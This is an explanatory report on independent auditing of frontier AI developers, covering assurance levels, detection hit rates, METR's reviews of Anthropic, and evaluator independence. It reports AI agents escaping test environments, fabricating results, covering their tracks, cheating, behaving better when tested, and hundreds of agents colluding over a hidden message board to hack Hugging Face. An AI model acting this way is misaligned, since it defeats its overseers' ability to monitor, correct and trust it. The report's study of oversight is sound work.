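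Finally, the auditor reports the exact claim it checked, the access it had, the method it used and what it concluded, along with anything it had to accept on the company's word.

### How much an audit takes on the company's word

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | What the auditor takes on the company's word | Feasible in January 2026? |
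|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information about the particular system under examination | Yes; the best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Less, since the auditor sees more non-public material and examines the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, across all the relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could conceal a deception large enough to matter | No |

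The paper recommends AAL-1 as the starting point for every frontier developer. The top two levels need technical and organisational methods that do not exist yet, and the paper asks companies and funders to pay for research and early trials.

A low assurance level is most useful when the developer is honest but may have made mistakes. An auditor at AAL-1 can find a weak test or an error in an argument while accepting the developer's data as accurate. If the developer is hiding results, the same audit may only repeat the developer's account under an outsider's name. Outsiders who worry about a company's motives therefore need more than AAL-1, but nobody can yet provide a level high enough to resolve their concern.

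The level describes how thorough the audit was, not how well the developer did. A developer could do well in a superficial audit, so readers who see a headline saying that a company "passed an independent audit" also need to know the audit's level.

### How much a clean result proves

A reader also needs to know the hit rate, the probability that a check finds a problem when there is one. Suppose an outsider thinks a model has a 10% chance of having a serious flaw, and suppose the check never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the flaw. A check with a 50% hit rate catches 50 of them and clears the other 50, along with all 900 sound models. That makes 950 clean results, 50 of them wrong, so a model with a clean result still has a 5.3% chance of being flawed. With a 90% hit rate, only 10 of 910 clean results are wrong, or 1.1%.

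If p is the chance of a flaw before the check and h is the hit rate, the chance after a clean result is

p(1 − h) / (p(1 − h) + 1 − p)

| Hit rate | Chance was 1% | Chance was 10% | Chance was 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 8.2% | 44% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Two people can read the same clean result and still disagree because they had different levels of concern before the check. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance of a problem would need a clean result from a check that detects such problems about 90% of the time to become as unconcerned as someone who started at about 10%.

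Only an extremely good check can show that a risk is very small. Coleman's rule can require a risk of around one in a million when the possible loss is enormous, and getting there from 10% would take a hit rate of about 99.999%.

False alarms weaken the evidence from a clean result only slightly, but they make an alarm much less conclusive. If the check with a 50% hit rate also flags 5% of sound models, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is 5.5% instead of 5.3%. An alarm raises that chance only to about 53%, so somebody has to investigate to find out whether the model is flawed.

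Running more checks helps if they fail for unrelated reasons. If ten independent checks each have a 50% chance of catching a serious flaw, and all ten find nothing, a 10% chance that the model has such a flaw falls to about 0.01%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that any serious flaw is one all ten checks would miss, perhaps because the model can detect that it is being tested. Ten clean results would then leave a 5.3% chance of a flaw, about the same as one clean result from a single check with a 50% chance of catching it. The number of tests in a risk report is therefore a poor guide to the strength of its evidence.

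### Why the hit rate for misalignment is poorly known

Doctors can estimate how often a scan misses tumours by following patients until the missed tumours cause symptoms. Nobody has a comparable collection of AI models whose serious misalignment arose naturally and was later confirmed. Researchers instead plant flaws in models and see whether others can find them.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one such exercise. One group trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. The three teams with access to the training data found the objective, and the fourth did not. All four teams were looking for the same flaw, so their 75% success rate is weak evidence of how often they would find a different one.

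In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR was not very impressed by this kind of evidence. The reviewers found it unsurprising that auditors could catch flaws so broad, common and easy to trigger, especially with access to the training data. They were worried about subtler or rarer misalignment.

In a later project called AuditBench, Anthropic had an AI agent investigate 56 models with planted flaws, using 13 sets of tools. The most effective tools used a second model to write many varied prompts for the suspect model. Tools for examining a model's internals helped mainly with the easier cases. Some tools produced accurate evidence when researchers tried them separately but did not help the agent, which might ignore the evidence, fail to distinguish it from the noise, or draw the wrong conclusion. So even a good measurement of a tool's accuracy doesn't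 establish the hit rate of an audit that uses it.

It is also unclear whether planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. Someone had to think of a planted flaw, so auditors may think of it too. But the people who plant a flaw can also train the model to hide it, which might not happen with a natural flaw.

Evaluation awareness is another problem because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour dropped to 0%. Researchers then partly suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test, and the rate rose to about 8%. This suppression might change the model's behaviour for other reasons, so the 8% is only a rough figure, but the original tests had apparently missed some misbehaviour.

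One response is to make tests more realistic. Research fellows at Anthropic gave an automated auditor the instructions, tools and code from real deployments, and the average "realism win rate" of its tests for cheating rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated about as often as before. The less realistic tests may already have been accurate, or the newer ones may still not have been realistic enough.

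It can be uncertain what share of incidents even a search of past records finds. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses a fourth, which happened in January and was recorded in a set of transcripts that the company had not realised involved internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. However well the first search detected break-ins in the transcripts it covered, it could not detect any in transcripts it left out.

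Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but at the 95% confidence level, the search's true hit rate could be as low as 47%. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they probably resemble each other more than they resemble an undiscovered incident.

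### What METR's reviews of Anthropic found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk several times, and its reviews show what an outside check can add when nobody knows how often such checks catch problems.

The first review covered the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues and took about ten weeks, ending in October 2025. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 was below a danger threshold. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, for instance that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its scores on tests of dangerous abilities. To test the answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed one, whose account was broadly consistent with the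 company's.

Anthropic had said that it put only negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that anyone had lied, but the company had apparently not checked carefully enough until an outsider asked.

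METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out evaluation awareness. This did not change METR's verdict, mainly because Opus 4 was not very capable. METR also said it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Details of that increase were among the few redactions that mattered to METR's assessment.

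For the March 2026 review of Opus 4.6, Anthropic again shared the unredacted report and a draft of its internal review with METR, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it rated itself "uncertain" about one of the four main claims behind that conclusion, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The tests relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not studied closely how often the model recognised them as artificial. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. For example, it had counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

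METR's other main objection was to the evidence that Opus 4.6 was not too capable. Anthropic relied mostly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Three had originally said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that being singled out might have pressured them, and couldn't tell how much.

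The reviewers filled part of the gap with evidence from outside Anthropic's report. According to METR's summary, they would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities coming to light. This is good evidence about what the model could do, because many people had been trying to get the most out of it, but weaker evidence about how it would behave in a rare, high-stakes situation.

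In May, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development. METR found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small, coarse staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research a great deal before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and there were no public reports of the model automating a key field.

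A reviewer can consistently accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it. But a reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion might think that Anthropic had a reliable way of measuring the risk. The outside evidence applied to one model that had been on sale for some time, and would not be available for a new model that Anthropic was using only internally.

Anthropic revised its arguments in response to these reviews. Between drafts of the first review, METR's list of significant issues shrank from six to three. In March, METR removed two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic rewrote its report. METR published both versions of that review, and did the same in May with the updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It advised readers to use the original reviews, which show how good Anthropic's argument was before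 anyone corrected it.

### How private information changed METR's view

Some of what Anthropic told METR privately was reassuring. For instance, METR had doubted whether the company knew enough about which training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic described the results of its automated scans of those tasks. It admitted that the scan had failed on 4% of them, but said people had done a basic check of these and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

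Other disclosures had the opposite effect. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was so similar to Opus 4.5 that dangerous goals were very unlikely. After learning more about how the training had changed and getting some uncertain results of its own, METR concluded that Opus 4.5's good behaviour offered no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. Anthropic also disclosed that a worrying score on a test of covert side tasks was probably too high because of problems with the experiment. This made METR slightly less worried about that score but slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

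These were mostly adjustments to individual parts of the argument, and METR wrote that redacted information had not greatly influenced its overall conclusions in March. In METR's October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from misalignment as of July had been low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

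Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably. METR's review lets outsiders partly correct for this, because they now know that the missing evidence was unfavourable, though not how unfavourable.

A reviewer's agreement that depends on a model's limited abilities also weakens as models become more capable. METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), suggested that this could happen quickly. It agreed that the models of mid-July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

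METR had much better access this time. Jurkovic and colleagues had described their earlier review as relatively lightweight. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish writes that they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed the company's researchers. METR's companion study concluded that AI development at Anthropic, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders mostly have to take METR's word for this finding, and one sceptic of very rapid AI progress complained that the study "is missing too much".

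### The four-company pilot

A review of one company's argument cannot show whether its rivals are any better. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16. The assessment covered the AI agents the companies use internally and the risk of "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without the company's knowledge or permission.

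The companies contributed their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly went against their users' intentions, including by breaking out of test environments, making up results, or trying to cover their tracks. METR's overview of its work that year (METR, 2026) grades incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user wanted. METR also tested what agents could do, partly with eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack into METR's own systems.

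The 44 incidents show that such behaviour occurred at more than one company. They don't show how common it was, because that also depends on how many tasks the agents had done and what share of their misbehaviour anyone had noticed. A company that logs everything will also have more incidents to hand over than one that logs very little. Ranking the developers by their share of the 44 would therefore be a mistake.

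METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. This is useful because readers can tell roughly how much of the argument they are missing. METR staff also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring, which is a more direct way to learn the monitoring's hit rate than reading the company's description.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

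A few months after the pilot, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk describe the episode in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, and one was a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* summarises their main findings. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a message board they were not meant to use, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them eventually joined the attack.

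Here the investigators knew something had gone wrong, so they did not depend on a test with an unknown hit rate. They could study what real agents did when able to attack a real company. Although nobody would choose to collect evidence this way, such cases help check claims about a model's tendencies.

According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the attack, although the agents had been hacking through various systems for two months. The company also let the researchers work in its offices for only a few days. Their 91-page report was still the fullest account of the attack. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the whole two months in less depth.

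Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents had already reached the open internet by May 26, and that an internal team noticed. OpenAI accepted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company's monitoring had detected a problem, but the company did not act on it in time. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI's staff could detect an escape would therefore have overrated its oversight.

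The investigators had too many messages to read by hand, so they used AI models similar to those involved in the incident to help analyse them. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the models reading it. The same weakness could affect any audit that uses AI to search millions of transcripts, including Anthropic's search for further break-ins. Anthropic's August risk report also includes a review by Claude of the report's misalignment argument. Claude may well spot errors in the reasoning, but its review can hardly count as independent because Claude is the kind of system being assessed.

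METR wants investigations like this to become routine. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, the investigation of the worst ones. The investigators would be able to run the models involved and examine their training data to find out what caused the behaviour and whether particular training tasks encouraged it. They would also ask, The Decoder reports, whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances, which nobody can determine from a week of transcripts.

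### Which claims outsiders can check now

The easiest capability claim to verify is that a model can do something. A single demonstration proves that a model can write a working attack on a computer system. Failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it can't, as Meta's weak hacking tests showed. In early 2026, METR thought it was still possible to design tests that would set an upper limit on what current models could do. This will become harder as the tasks get longer, because a test of whether a model can do a month of skilled work is expensive to build and run.

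A model's tendencies are much harder to check than its abilities, because the behaviour that matters may appear only when the model does not treat its situation as a test. Testers can prove that a model sometimes cheats, but no current method can show with high confidence that it would never do something much worse.

Safeguards are easier to check if an auditor can both attack them and read the logs. Claims about internal practice are also easier to check if the company gives an auditor access and the practice leaves a record. In March 2026, METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% towards 100%. An auditor could confirm that kind of coverage figure from the logs in a few days. Checking whether the monitors detect misbehaviour would take longer, because someone would have to test them on realistic examples. If a practice leaves no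 record, as with the employee whose agent deleted other people's jobs, an auditor can discover the gap but cannot reconstruct what happened.

A company's intentions leave less evidence. Board minutes and internal messages can show that executives discussed ignoring a safety rule, but the absence of such records proves little, because people who plan to break a promise don't need to write the plan down. The executives also may not have decided yet whether to follow the rule.

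Claims about future conduct are the hardest to verify, because an auditor can't inspect what hasn't happened yet. The auditor can still check whether a company kept its earlier promises and whether it is ready to keep the next one. If the promise is to pause training, the auditor could watch a rehearsal and ask who has the authority to stop a training run, though that would test the company's ability to stop rather than its willingness.

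## Who checks the evaluators

Few people who read METR's findings about Anthropic can repeat the work behind them. In its November study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Readers have to trust the evaluator to be competent and honest. If a second organisation reviews the evaluator's work, readers have to trust that organisation, and so on without end.

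This regress is not hopeless, because checking a sample of someone's work takes much less effort than doing all of it. If an evaluator falsifies 20 test results and a second organisation repeats a random tenth of the evaluator's tests, there is an 88% chance that it repeats at least one of the falsified ones. The second organisation also needs no dealings with the developer.

Without such a check, a dishonest evaluator can make a good test much less informative. If an evaluator finds 90% of serious flaws but keeps quiet about half of those it finds, it reports only 45% of them. When a model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, a clean report from this evaluator lowers that chance to 5.8%, whereas a clean report from an honest evaluator using the same test would lower it to 1.1%. Whether an evaluator is likely to keep quiet depends largely on who chooses it, who pays it, and what it is allowed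 to see and publish.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit. It licensed the auditors and could bar any who filed false reports, but each factory chose and paid its own.

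*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 factories to the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so a factory could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid every auditor the same flat fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit. Staff from engineering colleges then visited a random sample of the factories and measured the same pollutants again (a "back-check"). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

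Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit on particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Even if every violation they reported was real, at least 56% of the factories they reported as within the limit were exceeding it.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules while still filing false reports under the old ones, so a change of auditors does not by itself explain the improvement. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones cut the most. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for extreme violators, who now had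 more reason to fear that an auditor would expose them.

The Gujarat trial changed auditors' assignment, pay and back-checks together, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. It is also easier to measure soot a second time than to repeat a judgement about whether a model is hiding its aims. This probably makes biased evaluation a worse problem in AI, because an evaluator may only have to give the developer the benefit of the doubt, whereas Gujarat's auditors had to report false numbers to please a client.

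### Rating agencies and Arthur Andersen

Credit rating agencies, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors paid for the ratings for decades, until Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970 and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the ratings the two agencies gave to the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings on average. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, the gap disappeared. Given the timing, the change in who paid seems the best explanation, although this was not a randomised trial.

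Many people expected credit rating agencies' reputations to keep them honest, since an agency has little to sell except its opinion. But in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, a handful of banks were bundling thousands of mortgages into new securities, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its next deal to another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which the US Congress set up, reported that Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of those it rated that highly in 2006, 83% were later downgraded.

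Much of the error was probably honest, because the agencies' models gave a very low probability to a nationwide fall in house prices. But an analyst whose employer earns a fee from each deal has little reason to question an assumption that lets the deal go ahead. The big agencies also survived the scandal. They had all made similar mistakes, so investors had no obviously better agency to use, and many investment rules still required a rating.

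Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed after a scandal over its audits of the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, which together made up about 0.6% of Andersen's revenue. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, no sensible firm would have risked its reputation for so little money.

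But partners in Houston, rather than Andersen as a whole, made the decisions about Enron, and their careers depended on the account. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron collapsed in December 2001. In June 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

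Andersen lost everything, as the theory of reputation predicts, but the prospect of that loss had not kept the Houston partners honest. An evaluator's reputation is more reassuring if the people writing the report don't depend on a single client for their careers.

### How evaluators got inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company much as supervisors do at some banks. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess both its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow.

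Six days later, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic said it would pay for Accenture's part directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* adds that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can do similar work for other developers.

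Accenture already had a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies had formed a joint business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. An alarming report from Faculty could put off customers that other parts of Accenture are trying to win.

Accenture does not need Anthropic's money. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would be about 0.3% of Accenture's yearly revenue. But Enron's share of Andersen's revenue was also tiny, and Andersen still failed as its auditor. How much Faculty's managers and evaluators depend on the Anthropic account matters more than the account's share of Accenture's revenue, and the companies have not published that information.

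On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it in a way that depends on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition. The third still leaves evaluators with a reason to please the developer. Even if Gujarat's factories had paid their auditors the same fee whatever the result, an auditor who wanted to be hired again the next year would have had a reason to write a favorable report.

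Anthropic gave METR much better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters, the six-person team has company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these in public as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

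Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is on this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. The highest tier, which includes METR, adds access similar to an employee's.

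Requiring approval at the lowest tier gives Anthropic time to find out whether a new evaluator can keep a secret. But it also lets Anthropic see what an evaluator tends to write before deciding whether to promote it. An evaluator hoping to move up could reasonably conclude that a harsh first report would not help its chances.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

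Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

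The companies have reason to worry that an evaluator who works with two rivals could carry secrets from one to the other. Anthropic's worry about speeding up its rivals is partly about safety, as Sam McCandlish argued in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced.

However, some of the proposed protections would make evaluation much less useful. One was for company employees to watch the evaluators as they work, but staff are unlikely to speak freely to an evaluator while a colleague is watching. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would limit leaks but make it harder to judge developers by the same standard, as METR tried to do in its four-company pilot.

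METR has the right to object publicly to a redaction. By using it, METR can give readers a rough idea of how much the company has withheld, but only if it is willing to annoy the company that gives it access.

METR has described how outside investigations can be difficult. OpenAI first planned two days for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but it took six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They also said they had worried that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced how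 they wrote and edited it.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for this work. Access can still influence an evaluator much as a fee does, because the developer can refuse it next time. METR's reasoning was public-spirited, since outsiders would learn less if developers stopped inviting evaluators in. Even so, the report was somewhat gentler than it might have been, and readers can't tell by how much.

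### Doubts about METR's independence

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) is the most direct attack on METR. It argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has. The post also points to personal ties. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In financial auditing, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

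Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund charities that support METR. Protos did not verify this. Moskovitz says that his foundation holds all of the shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving, one of the charities, says that the shares did not literally go to it.

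METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* lists Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation among METR's funders, but notes that developers give METR free access to models for testing. METR can probably afford to lose any one donor. CNBC (2026) reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

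I think the money is less worrying than the friendships. A donor whose charity owns Anthropic shares is several steps away from an evaluator reading transcripts, and there is no evidence that such a donor has ever asked METR to change a finding. Friends can influence each other without asking for anything. An evaluator who knows and likes Anthropic's researchers may more readily believe that a gap in their evidence was an honest oversight, and may often be right.

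METR's published work seems independent, since it has rejected some of Anthropic's main arguments. But METR has so far agreed with the company's overall conclusions about risk, so it hasn't yet had to publish a finding that would oblige Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model. Andersen's employees also raised objections at Enron, and the problems began when acting on those objections became expensive.

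A stricter rule that excluded everyone with a friend or former colleague at a developer might leave almost nobody to do the work. Many of the people who know how to evaluate frontier models learned at the companies that build them. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and its staff include people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It could instead keep people with close personal ties to a developer off reviews of that developer, and publish the remaining ties for each review.

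### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. It gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much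 to outside safety organisations and implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, and denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company says the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, but it did not say publicly what the further breach was. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

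Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator might still tell it something he was not allowed to share, and a company might enforce a reasonable rule more strictly against its critics. thezvi reports that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, but those outsiders had not seen OpenAI's evidence.

The dismissals may make evaluation harder, whichever side is right. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong cannot easily avoid repeating it, so their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear by writing down what staff may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish them for it. METR proposed the following week that developers let it interview staff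 in private. OpenAI says it remains committed to embedded evaluators, and on October 9 it was still finalising contracts with them.

### Ways to make evaluators more independent

The main proposals differ in who would choose the evaluators and who would pay them.

| Remedy | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund with random assignment | The fund, by lot | All developers, through a levy | Needs enough capable evaluators |
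| Accreditation | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | Evaluators still want repeat business |
| A body that inspects evaluators | The developer | The developer | Inspectors see only a sample, usually afterwards |
| Government evaluators | The government | Taxpayers | Without legal powers, they need an invitation |

A pooled fund comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, provided that developers do not choose which evaluators it pays. If they do, evaluators have the same reason to please them as if the developers paid directly. Random assignment would be hard at first, because there are few evaluators and some specialise in a single risk. It can also be hard to pass into law. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a plan in which an independent board would assign a rating agency to each new security of the kind that had contributed to the financial crisis. The final law left the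 decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which studied the plan and never adopted it.

Accreditation would mainly help with competence, which matters because outside evaluators can make serious mistakes. ITPro reports that misconfigurations by Irregular, a company that tests AI models, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House Accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators without specifying who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, and independent reviews of the auditors' work. Her company sells accredited audits, so it would benefit from such rules, but the Accord does leave these questions open. Accreditation alone is still unlikely to keep auditors honest, since Gujarat's auditors had licences when they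 filed their false reports.

The United States tried the third remedy after Enron, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. In 2023 the board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected. This shows that its inspectors find problems that the auditors missed or ignored, but the rate can't be generalized to all audits because the board deliberately picks many of the riskier ones.

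The board's own inspections were compromised when KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million over this and its staff's cheating on training exams. A similar body for AI could rerun some of an evaluator's tests and reread some of its transcripts, but it would need its own access to the developer and would have to keep its inspection plans secret.

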